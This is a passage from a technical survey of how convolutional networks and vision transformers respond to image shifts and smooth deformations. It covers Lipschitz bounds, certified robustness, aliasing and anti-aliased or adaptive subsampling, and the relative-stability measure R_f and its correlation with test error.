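A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant near one image can be tighter than a bound for all images. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, obtain such local bounds for AlexNet and the larger VGG-16 by tracking which values the rectifiers set to zero.

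### What normalisation does to class separation

Normalising the filters can greatly weaken Wiatowski and Bölcskei's guarantee. In AlexNet, setting the Lipschitz bound of each of the five convolutional layers to 1, and adjusting the biases to match, divides the final features by about 2,510. The largest observed ratio for pairs of photographs therefore drops from 0.0073 to about 0.000003.

The deformation bound for the normalised network still allows a change of at least 6.3 R‖τ‖∞‖f‖ for some signals, where R is about half a cycle per pixel for a sharp image. This is less than half the distance between the features of two typical photographs only if no point moves by more than a millionth of a pixel. Larger movements need not change the network's decisions, but the guarantee bounds the change in the features relative to the image's norm ‖f‖ instead of the distance between classes.

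Zou and colleagues propose a measure that does not change under rescaling. They divide the squared distance between the average features of two classes by the sum of two squared Lipschitz constants, one for each class. They tested it on networks with random filters by training a linear classifier on the features to distinguish the digits 3 and 8. Networks with higher values of the measure tended to make fewer errors, and the trend was clearer with four layers than with three. Zou and colleagues leave open how to use the measure for training, because the weights affect both the numerator and the denominator.

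### When every layer learns

The kernel representation corresponds to a very wide network in which only the last layer learns. Training all layers can lead to a different kernel. If the network is wide enough and starts from suitable random weights, each weight barely moves during training, and the output depends almost linearly on these small changes. The network then behaves like a linear classifier with fixed features, whose kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, show that these features are not Lipschitz continuous for rectifier networks.

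The instability comes from the kink in the rectifier. The effect of changing a weight in an early layer depends on whether the rectifier after it is on or off, and the rectifier switches abruptly. If the input vector turns by a small angle, the proportion of rectifiers that switch is proportional to the angle. The squared change in this part of the features is too, so the change itself grows like the square root of the angle, as it did for the bar with a moving edge. Turning an input of norm 1 by 0.01 radians changes it by 0.01 but changes this part of the features by 0.08, which is 8 times as much. For an angle of 0.0001 radians, the change in the features is 80 times the change in the input.

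The square root carries over to the deformation bound, which for n layers contains a term proportional to n^(7/4) ‖∇τ‖∞^(1/2). Making a deformation 100 times smaller therefore reduces this term only tenfold. The term proportional to ‖∇τ‖∞ grows as n² instead of n, partly because the features themselves get larger with depth. In a test on digits using two convolutional layers, small deformations changed these features faster than they changed those of the kernel in which only the last layer learns.

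In return, the neural tangent kernel can represent more functions. For two-layer networks, a function needs one fewer derivative to guarantee that it belongs to the kernel's RKHS. Bietti and Mairal suggest that training all layers may therefore produce functions that are less stable but better at telling signals apart. They also warn that real networks have finite width and do not belong to this RKHS, so these networks may be less stable than the theory implies.

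### Penalising the norm

If a small norm guarantees stability, training could penalize ‖F‖. But nobody can compute this norm for an ordinary convolutional network, so *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon et al., 2018) replaces it with upper or lower bounds.

Spectral norms provide the upper bound, and pairs of signals provide lower bounds. If two signals have features at most 1 apart and the network's outputs differ by 5, the norm must be at least 5. The training method can search for such pairs among noisy copies of an image, or among slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled copies. The penalty then discourages the network from responding strongly to small deformations. For very small deformations, it is nearly the same as a penalty that Simard and his co-authors used earlier.

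In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, penalties on spectral norms alone gave little protection against adversarial perturbations, which are small disturbances chosen to cause errors. Combining them with penalties from lower bounds worked better, and often gave the highest accuracy when training data were scarce. When the researchers enforced strict limits on the spectral norms from the start, training hardly reduced the error, so they began with loose limits and tightened them over the first few passes through the data.

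### Training under a Lipschitz constraint

Other researchers build a Lipschitz constraint into the network. If the map from images to class scores is Lipschitz with constant L, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 L times the size of a perturbation. When the highest score exceeds the next by m, no perturbation smaller than m/(√2 L) can change the predicted class. This bound, called the certified radius, is 0.35 when L = 1 and m = 0.5. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, that certifying a prediction takes no more computation than running the network once.

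Any network can satisfy the constraint by rescaling its scores, but this also shrinks the leads and the certified radii. The radii are useful only if the network's true Lipschitz constant is close to the product of the layer bounds. Many designs therefore use orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector, so that each layer reaches its bound. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies this approach to DeepLabV3, a network that labels every pixel of an image, and reports little extra training time. It also describes the Lipschitz constant as a way to choose between accuracy and robustness, since a tighter limit usually improves robustness but lowers accuracy. According to *LiST*, many earlier methods fixed the constant at 1.

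The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation of size ε. Accuracy under actual attacks is an upper bound, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that Lipschitz-based methods had struggled with model size, training efficiency and performance on ImageNet. Its networks have Lipschitz constant 1 and between one and two billion parameters, and they improve certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at ε = 1 over earlier Lipschitz networks. On three datasets of smaller images, they achieve the best certified and ordinary accuracy so far. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) constrains the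 network as a whole instead of each layer separately, and reports competitive accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with much tighter Lipschitz bounds. The constraint therefore reduces accuracy less than it used to, although these comparisons are mostly with other constrained networks.

Such certificates protect against noise much better than against deformations. In a grey image with brightness between 0 and 1, moving a white disc with a radius of 10 pixels by s pixels changes the image by a Euclidean distance of about √(40s). A certified radius of 1 therefore covers shifts of only up to 1/40 of a pixel. Bietti and Mairal's bound for rectifier networks could extend the protection to larger shifts, because the product of spectral norms in the bound equals 1 when each layer's norm is 1. But the bound requires Gaussian pooling between layers, whereas Hu and colleagues shift feature maps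 to combine information from different positions.

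## How trained networks respond to small shifts

Real networks reduce resolution by keeping one value out of every few and dropping the others, whereas Wiatowski and Bölcskei model pooling as a rescaling that loses no information. The values a network keeps depend on the exact position of the image, so shifting a photograph by a single pixel can change the label a trained network gives it.

### Dropping samples

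Keeping every second value of the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, …, starting with the first, gives 1, 1, 1, … . If the pattern first shifts by one position, the result is 0, 0, 0, … . In an image, fine stripes would become either a white area or a black one. This is called aliasing, where a frequency too high for the coarser grid appears as a lower one, here as constant brightness.

The standard remedy is to blur the signal before dropping samples. For stripes that alternate between 0 and 1, averaging each value with its neighbour gives 1/2 everywhere, so the kept values are the same whether or not the stripes have moved. But the blur achieves this stability by removing the stripes, so later layers cannot distinguish them from a uniform grey signal of brightness 1/2, which gives the same values.

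The scattering transform avoids this kind of loss by filtering and taking the modulus before it averages. Subtracting each value's left neighbour from it turns the stripes into 1, −1, 1, −1, …, and the modulus turns this into 1, 1, 1, …, while plain grey gives 0. Blurring and subsampling leave both results unchanged. But a trained network need not represent the stripes this way.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, worked out when subsampling is harmless. According to the sampling theorem, a grid that keeps every s-th value can represent only frequencies below one cycle per 2s pixels. If a feature map r contains no higher frequencies, the kept values determine all the others:

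r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the kept positions and B is a fixed weighting function. Adding this up over all x gives every kept value the same total weight. The sum of the kept values is therefore a fixed fraction of the sum over the whole map, which does not change when the map shifts. Many networks end by averaging each feature map over all positions (global average pooling), so under this condition their output would be exactly invariant.

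If the maps contain higher frequencies, exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor. This factor is 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts meets the condition.

### Moving photographs by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested how six networks trained on ImageNet respond to one-pixel shifts that were not chosen to fool them, using 1,000 photographs for each network. In one test, they cut a square out of each photograph, then cut a second square of the same size one pixel further along the diagonal. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. People cannot see the difference between the two images. One version of ResNet-50 changed its answer for 14% of the cropped photographs and 29% of the shrunken ones. Another version, from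 a different software library, did so for 6% and 20%.

The networks had seen randomly cropped images during training, which should have taught them to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that this worked mainly for typical images. They used the features of ResNet-50 to measure how closely each photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for photographs with very similar neighbours, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Photographers tend to show a dog's face large and in the centre, and the shrunken photographs depart from this pattern.

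Azulay and Weiss also trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. The network without subsampling was fully invariant to translations, even for images shrunk to a size it had never seen. Its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of the other network. However, keeping every feature map at full resolution takes too much computation for large images.

### Blurring before subsampling

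Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added blurring to commonly used networks. Max-pooling by a factor of 2 is equivalent to taking the maximum of neighbouring values at every position and then keeping every second result. The first step is equivariant to shifts and only the second causes aliasing, so Zhang blurred the values between the two steps.

Max-pooling turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one position first changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur that weights three neighbouring values in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer together and have equal averages.

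In ResNet-50, a five-pixel-wide blur raised consistency, the rate at which two shifted crops of an ImageNet photograph received the same label, from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, despite the loss of fine detail. In a VGG network trained on shifted CIFAR-10 images, a seven-pixel blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%. When Zhang let training adjust a five-pixel filter, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, because the training objective does not reward shift invariance directly. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) proposed a blur that the network predicts separately for each location from the image's content.

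Blurring only partly solves the problem because of the non-linearities. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.75 from the two blurred results above and applies a rectifier. The first becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second 0, 0, 0, 0, so their averages differ again. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the network's answer about 15% of the time.

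Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that a better blur would not solve this, because even after a perfect low-pass filter, the two sets of kept values differ and the rectifier treats them differently. They also state that the averages stay equal if the non-linearity is an integer power, such as the square or the cube. This holds for the square but not for the cube. A cosine sampled three times per period, starting at a crest, has the values 1, −1/2, −1/2, and their cubes average 1/4. Half a sampling step later, the values are 1/2, −1, 1/2, and their cubes average −1/4.

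### Choosing the grid by its content

Chaman and Dokmanić replaced the fixed sampling grid with one that depends on the input. There are four ways to keep every second pixel in both directions, and a one-pixel shift only swaps them. Their adaptive sampling computes all four reduced maps and keeps the one with the largest norm, so it selects the same values before and after the shift. It always reduces the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 1, 1, 1, …, which distinguishes the pattern from plain grey but not from plain white.

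In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, adaptive sampling raised consistency from 80.4% to 100% and accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The best network that used only blurring reached 87.9% consistency. Networks with adaptive sampling were perfectly consistent even before training, and they remained so on unfamiliar images, such as CIFAR-10 test images that Chaman and Dokmanić flipped upside down. Flipping the images reduced consistency from 98.2% to 89.2% in networks with blurring and from 97.8% to 84.9% in networks trained on shifted images.

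Perfect consistency under shifts does not by itself make a network useful. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the example of a network that always outputs zeros, and proposes using data to learn the rule for choosing the sampling grid.

Choosing the grid with the largest norm has the same weakness as aligning a signal to its maximum. If one grid holds the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and the other 1, −1, 1, −1, their norms are equal, and arbitrarily small noise can change which one the layer keeps. The layer is therefore not Lipschitz continuous, and the theorems about nonexpansive networks do not apply to it.

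### Image borders

The perfect scores hold for shifts that wrap around, where pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene instead leaves the picture and new content enters.

Padding is another source of position dependence. A filter at the edge needs values from outside the image, and most networks fill in zeros. On a white image of brightness 1, a filter that averages three adjacent pixels then gives 2/3 at the edge and 1 elsewhere. Each further layer of this kind spreads the difference one pixel inwards. Deep features can therefore depend on their distance from the border even without subsampling.

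Chaman and Dokmanić repeated their CIFAR-10 tests with zero padding and ordinary crops. The consistency of ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling dropped from 100% to 95.1%, compared with 90.8% for the unmodified network. The test changed the padding and the type of shift together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured the effect of ordinary crops on newer networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible, and moved the crop by up to one pixel in each direction. One test checked whether the label changed. A stricter test used the features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed the match. AFC is a convolutional network whose design guarantees invariance to wrap-around shifts. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on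 a very large collection of unlabelled images.

| Network | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Most similar picture changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

AFC did best but lost its perfect score. Despite its large-scale training, DINOv2 was no more stable than ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network. The figures in the last column look worse for recognition than they are. Among 1,300 pictures of one class, several may be almost equally similar to the photograph, so a tiny change in the features can change their ranking.

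Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. It scores every 140-by-140-pixel crop of a 224-by-224-pixel image with a fixed filter and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a one-pixel shift, that crop usually remains in the image and still has the highest score. Of the 87 × 87 crops that appear in at least one of the shifted images, 83 × 83 appear in all of them. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the network therefore receives the same input for at least (83/87)², or 91%, of images. With DINOv2 and a random filter, the most similar picture then changed for only 5.3% of photographs. Accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 82.7%, although the crop covers just 39% of the image area.

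### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. This subsamples the image by a factor of 16 in a single step. Attention then updates each vector with a weighted combination of the others.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, removed most of the aliasing from XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutions. They reduced the resolution in several small steps and removed high frequencies before each. They also computed the non-linearities on a finer grid and filtered the result before returning to the coarser one. XCiT computes its attention weights from inner products between feature maps, summed over all positions. These stay the same if both maps shift together, so the attention itself is equivariant. The table shows how often the smaller XCiT kept its label after a wrap-around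 shift.

| XCiT-Nano | Accuracy | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Adaptive sampling | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

Adaptive sampling helps much less with half-pixel shifts because no choice of grid recovers the original values after such a shift. The alias-free network handles both kinds of shift almost equally well, but takes more computation. In the larger XCiT-Small, the alias-free version reached 99.4% for half-pixel shifts, and its accuracy was 0.2 percentage points below the original's.

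The position of the patch grid still matters in recent large models. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, ran DINOv3 on street scenes four times, moving the grid by half a patch each time, and averaged the aligned predictions. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.9% to 53.5%, but the running time roughly quadrupled. About half of this gain also came from averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts. Moving the grid helped more when DINOv2 was used to match points between pictures, raising accuracy from 24.4% to 28.2%.

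The last layers of a convolutional network can make it sensitive to shifts. VGG-16, for example, ends with dense layers, which give every position its own weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) used global average pooling instead and tested shifts of up to 50 pixels on 160 ImageNet classes. The average relative loss in performance fell from 0.09 to 0.05, and the smallest version had 82,000 trainable weights instead of 5.2 million. A periodic sensitivity remained, because only shifts by a multiple of the pooling step realign the image with the grid.

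### Shift sensitivity and depth

In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) measured whether features become more invariant with depth in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They gave the network images and copies with small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. For each layer, they looked for weighted sums over the positions of a feature map that correlate strongly between the two versions. The equivariance score is the average correlation. The invariance score also requires the same weights for both versions, so the features must stay in place.

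The invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the first layers to about 0.34 in the last, while equivariance declined from about 0.95. Both patterns appeared within the first ten passes through the training data. In the deepest layer, training on transformed images raised invariance from 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62.

The score rises with depth, as the theory predicts, but even in the deepest layer it is far below 1. Some of the rise may come from the shrinking maps, since shorter weight vectors align better by chance. Two random vectors have an average alignment of about 0.2 if they have 16 entries, and about 0.025 if they have 1,000.

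Azulay and Weiss found an apparently opposite trend when they trained separate classifiers on the features of different layers and moved the image by one pixel. The label changed less than 5% of the time with early layers and more often with deeper layers. Both results can be true because Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between maps, whereas whether a label changes depends on how large the change in the features is compared with the differences between classes.

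*Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* reports an experiment on which layers are useful for which task. The network used fixed wavelets, the modulus and average pooling in its last two layers. Decision trees used the network's features to locate the eyes, nose and mouth in 8,776 face images, or to recognize MNIST digits. The table gives each layer's share of the total importance, which measures how much decisions based on that layer's features improved the trees' predictions.

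| Layer | Left eye | Digits | Digits moved by up to 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 43% | 9% |
| 2 | 26% | 34% | 28% |
| 3 | 9% | 19% | 62% |

The trees relied mostly on layer 1 to find an eye and mostly on layer 3 once the digits moved. The comparison between the two digit columns is more reliable because both use the same features.

In this network, each average pooling step halves the bound on how much the features change under a shift, but also halves the bound on their norm. This shrinkage cannot explain why the trees favored layer 3, because a decision tree compares single features with thresholds and is unaffected by rescaling them. The deep features were still not invariant enough to compensate for the movement, which raised the error rate from 4.2% to 9.6%.

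### Failures that the theorems allow

None of these measurements contradicts the theorems. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* considers signals with N samples that wrap around, and proves that suitably normalised networks are nonexpansive even if they simply drop samples. The alternating pattern satisfies this bound. It differs from its shifted copy by 1 at all N positions, so the distance between them is √N. After subsampling, the distance falls to √(N/2), even though aliasing changes every kept value.

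The same paper extends the bound for cartoon functions to a row of pixels that shows a scene with one sharp-edged region. If the scene moves by a fraction t of the row's width, the features change by at most

4K √N √t,

where K limits the slopes and the brightness of the region. For a shift of one pixel, t is 1/N and the bound is 4K at any resolution. Take a bar of brightness 1 that covers half of a 224-pixel row, so that K = 1. Its norm is √112 ≈ 10.6, and the bound allows a change of 38% of that. The pixels themselves change by at most √2, or 13%.

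Counts of changed labels cannot refute such a bound, because it limits how much the features change, and even a very small change in the features can flip the label of an image near the classifier's threshold. Ordinary trained networks also lack the normalisation that the bound assumes. An experiment would contradict the bound only if it found a normalised network whose features change by more than the image does, and none of these experiments measured that.

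Zhang's measurements on a VGG network confirm the discrete theory's rule for shifts by a multiple of the total pooling factor. With wrap-around shifts, equivariance was perfect up to the first subsampling step, and after that only for shifts by a multiple of the subsampling factor. The rule does not cover the other shifts, where perfect equivariance failed.

Theorem 1 covers shifts of any size, but its continuous pooling matches a real network only if the maps contain no frequencies too high for the next grid to represent. Most trained networks violate this condition, and zero padding violates the condition that a layer treat all positions alike. The network of Michaeli and Soudry nearly meets both conditions for wrap-around shifts, and it is almost invariant even to half-pixel shifts.

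*Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* attributes vertical invariance to the network's structure rather than to its specific filters and non-linearities. The measurements count against taking this to mean that the choice of filters and non-linearities doesn't matter. On a pixel grid, the filters determine how much high-frequency content reaches each subsampling step, and a rectifier can add more, so both affect how invariant the features are.

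## How trained networks respond to small deformations

Choosing a sampling grid carefully can make a network invariant to shifts, but it cannot undo bending, which moves parts of an image relative to one another. The theorems that bound the effect of bending assume conditions that ordinary training does not guarantee, so since 2018 several groups have measured how trained networks respond to bent images.

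### Pooling before and after training

For many years, designers put pooling layers between convolutional layers to make networks stable to small deformations. Later networks left out most of these layers and classified images at least as well. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) compared the two designs using variants of the VGG network.

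Each ImageNet photograph was deformed by moving the control points of a 5-by-5 grid by up to 10 pixels in each direction and interpolating smoothly between them. Neighbouring control points are roughly 50 pixels apart, so the deformation gradient is typically between 0.1 and 0.2. The change in each layer was measured as the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the features of the original and deformed photographs, divided by the median distance between the features of two different photographs. A value of 1 means that deforming a photograph changes its features as much as replacing it with another photograph typically does.

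Before training, networks with max-pooling were more stable to deformations than networks that reduce resolution with strided convolutions, which compute their output only at every second position. During training, the networks with pooling became considerably more sensitive and those without it became more stable, so both ended up with nearly the same sensitivity in each layer. On CIFAR-10, Ruderman and colleagues compared five ways of reducing resolution, including keeping one pixel of every 2-by-2 block, and the initial differences again largely disappeared.

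Pooling therefore doesn't determine how stable a trained network is. Ruderman and colleagues also conclude that pooling makes a network too stable at first, so training has to reduce that stability.

### Smoother filters

Networks without pooling layers can get an effect similar to pooling from smooth filters. A filter whose weights are all equal averages its input, just as average pooling does. More generally, a smooth filter acts like a coarser filter combined with a blur. Smooth filters may therefore partly replace the pooling between layers that Bietti and Mairal's stability theorem assumes.

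Ruderman and colleagues measured a filter's smoothness by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights. This gives 0 for a constant filter and about 1.9 for a 3-by-3 filter with independent Gaussian weights. The second value is about 12√2/9 because the filter has 9 weights and 12 pairs of neighbours, which differ on average by √2 times the average absolute weight. Their random filters averaged 1.87.

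Blurring the random initial filters made untrained networks more stable, which shows that smooth filters are enough to provide some stability. Ruderman and colleagues then tested whether networks learn smooth filters when a task requires stability. They built classification tasks from MNIST in which each class consisted of deformed copies of a single digit image, and varied the maximum displacement between tasks. Networks trained on tasks with larger displacements learned smoother filters.

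Filters also became smoother during ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even in networks with pooling. When Ruderman and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, networks with different ways of reducing resolution no longer converged to the same pattern of stability, so the images alone were not enough to override the influence of the architecture.

### Comparing deformations with noise

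These experiments do not show whether more stable networks classify better. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied this using random deformations whose size and smoothness they could control. On an image with coordinates u and v between 0 and 1, the horizontal displacement is

τ_u(u, v) = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

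where the sum runs over positive integers i and j with i² + j² ≤ c². The coefficients C_ij are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical displacement follows the same rule. T controls the size of the deformation and c limits how finely it varies. For a given average squared gradient, this distribution is the most random one possible. The sines keep the border of the image fixed, so the whole picture never shifts.

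With c = 3, four terms remain for each direction, so eight random numbers describe the deformation. Petrini and colleagues mostly used displacements of about one pixel, because the effect of smaller ones depends heavily on the interpolation method. For a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image with c = 3, a root-mean-square displacement of one pixel gives a root-mean-square gradient of about 0.2. In an image ten times as wide, the same displacement gives a gradient of 0.02.

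They compared the network's response to such a deformation with its response to random noise η. The norm of the noise equals the average distance ‖L_τ f − f‖ between an image and its deformed copy. Writing Φ for the network's output and ⟨ ⟩ for the median over test images and random disturbances, they define

D_f = ⟨‖Φ(L_τ f) − Φ(f)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖²⟩,

G_f = ⟨‖Φ(f + η) − Φ(f)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖²⟩,

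R_f = D_f / G_f,

where f and h are different test images. The subscript f is their symbol for the network and does not refer to a signal. D_f measures sensitivity to deformations, G_f measures sensitivity to noise, and R_f is the relative stability. The common denominator cancels in R_f.

For the identity map, R_f is about 1, because the deformation and the noise change the image by about the same distance. So a value below 1 shows that the network handles deformations better than raw pixels do. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's deformation bound cannot show this. Since R_f compares squared distances, a value of 0.01 means that a deformation moves the output about a tenth as far as noise does.

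### Relative stability and test error

Before training, R_f was close to 1 in every layer of the networks that Petrini and colleagues tested. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for two strong families of convolutional networks, ResNet and EfficientNet, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In trained networks, it fell steadily from layer to layer. The decrease required at least about 1,000 training images, and R_f continued to fall as the training set grew.

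Simpler networks did not show this change. In a fully connected network, where each unit receives input from every unit in the preceding layer, R_f started near 1 and increased during training. LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, reached only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error followed the approximate formula

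test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

For R_f = 0.01, this gives an error rate of 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. Halving the error to 1% would require reducing R_f fourfold, to 0.0025. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and the test error was 0.97, so R_f accounts for about 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the error. D_f alone, with a correlation of 0.62, accounts for only 38%.

The relation was weaker on most other datasets. The table gives the correlations between the logarithm of the test error and the logarithm of each of the three measures.

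| Dataset | D_f | G_f | R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

On house numbers, sensitivity to deformations alone predicted error better than R_f did. On Tiny ImageNet, the simplest networks failed to train and are missing from the comparison. Their absence narrows the range of error rates, which tends to lower a correlation.

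The formula is based on 15 convolutional and fully connected architectures from 2019 or earlier, none of them vision transformers. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) also studies smooth deformations, using CIFAR-10 networks from several architecture groups. It instead tests whether a small set of probes, derived from some networks and training images, also separates other networks on new images.

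### What this does to the original hypothesis

When Petrini and colleagues enlarged the training set, sensitivity to small deformations, D_f, rose for some combinations of network and dataset and fell for others. Sensitivity to noise, G_f, always rose. Rescaling the outputs cannot explain these changes, because both measures are relative to the distance between the outputs for different images. Bruna and Mallat proposed that deep networks succeed because they become stable to small deformations, but if this were the whole explanation, D_f should fall as networks improve.

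The correlations in the G_f column are negative, so better networks were also more sensitive to noise. Training therefore makes a network much more responsive to most changes of the image than to smooth deformations, rather than simply less responsive. The stability measure that correlates best with accuracy on most of these datasets is the ratio of these two responses, whereas Mallat's condition limits only the response to deformations.

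This also weakens Ruderman and colleagues' conclusion that training has to counteract pooling. They did not measure the response to noise, so part of the increase they saw in networks with pooling may come from a general rise in sensitivity.

Petrini and colleagues use a task in which only one coordinate of the input determines the class to illustrate why accuracy and noise sensitivity may rise together. Suppose two training points lie on opposite sides of the boundary and close to it, but differ greatly in the irrelevant coordinates. A network that depends on all coordinates can change its output gradually along the long path between them, whereas one that ignores the irrelevant coordinates must change its output over the short distance across the boundary. The second network's output is steep there, so noise has a large effect. In this task, R_f falls in inverse proportion to the number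 of training examples, and ResNets behaved similarly over part of the range.

A correlation across architectures does not show that relative stability causes accuracy, because the architectures also differ in depth, connections and number of weights. An EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet had a lower R_f and a lower error on CIFAR-10 than the same architecture without pretraining, but pretraining may also have improved its features in many other ways.

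A low R_f is not enough for accuracy. For example, a feature that measures only the energy in an image's finest pixel-to-pixel variations would have a very low R_f. A typical photograph has little of this energy, and a smooth deformation barely changes the amount, whereas noise adds a lot. But the feature would be nearly useless for telling a cat from a dog.

Testing whether R_f causally affects accuracy would require changing R_f without changing anything else that affects accuracy. One could try adding random deformations to the training images, but this changed R_f only slightly in Petrini and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18.

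### How networks lose positions

In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) looked for the operations that lower R_f and distinguished two kinds of pooling that a network can learn. Spatial pooling averages over neighbouring positions, as smooth filters do. Channel pooling combines the feature maps of different filters. For example, if one filter is a rotated copy of another, adding their responses makes the result less sensitive to rotation. King and colleagues build groups of rotated templates into their networks, whereas an ordinary network has to learn such filters.

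To separate the two effects, Tomasini and colleagues took trained networks and randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers, which destroys channel pooling but leaves each filter intact. R_f still fell with depth, but by less than in the original networks, so both kinds of pooling contribute. In a VGG network with eight convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, layers 2 to 6 learned smoother filters, while layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. In those three layers, the decrease in R_f came from channel pooling.

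Tomasini and colleagues then studied an artificial task that spatial pooling alone can solve. Each image is black except for two bright pixels, and the network must decide whether they lie in the same patch of a fixed size. Suppose the pixels lie on a line and each layer sums neighbouring pairs of values, halving the resolution. After k layers, each value is the number of bright pixels in a patch of width 2^k. Moving a bright pixel by one position changes these values only if it crosses the edge of a patch, which happens with probability about 1/2^k. D_f therefore falls by a factor of about 32 over five layers.

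The rectifier makes noise accumulate. The sum of 32 independent noise values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 typically has a magnitude of about 5.7, because positive and negative values largely cancel. If a rectifier first sets the negative values to zero, the 32 values average 0.4 and their sum is about 13. The total of the squared sums over all patches grows in proportion to the patch width. Over five layers, G_f therefore rises by a factor of about 32, and R_f falls by a factor of about 1,000.

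The fall is slower if the layers keep the full resolution. Repeated averaging then spreads each bright pixel over a width proportional to √k, as heat spreads along a rod. D_f falls like 1/k and G_f rises like √k, so between layers 1 and 9, D_f falls ninefold, G_f triples and R_f falls 27-fold. Tomasini and colleagues confirmed these rates in trained networks through much of their depth. For the full-resolution case, they used a second task, in which the label depends on the distance between the two bright pixels.

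In this explanation, noise sensitivity is a by-product of pooling and does not itself help classification. Most of the change caused by noise is a positive background that is nearly the same for every noise sample. In a patch of 32 values, this background makes up about 94% of the squared change. A later layer could subtract it if the noise level were constant. Petrini and colleagues instead attribute the large effect of noise to the steepness of the output near the boundary between classes. Both effects may occur in real networks.

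When Tomasini and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, better networks still had a lower R_f and a higher G_f, so clean training images do not explain the results.

### Learning stability and content together

Stability and accuracy may also emerge together in networks because both depend on recognising the same parts of an image. Tomasini and Wyart (2024) develop this explanation in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, using a family of artificial images called the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model.

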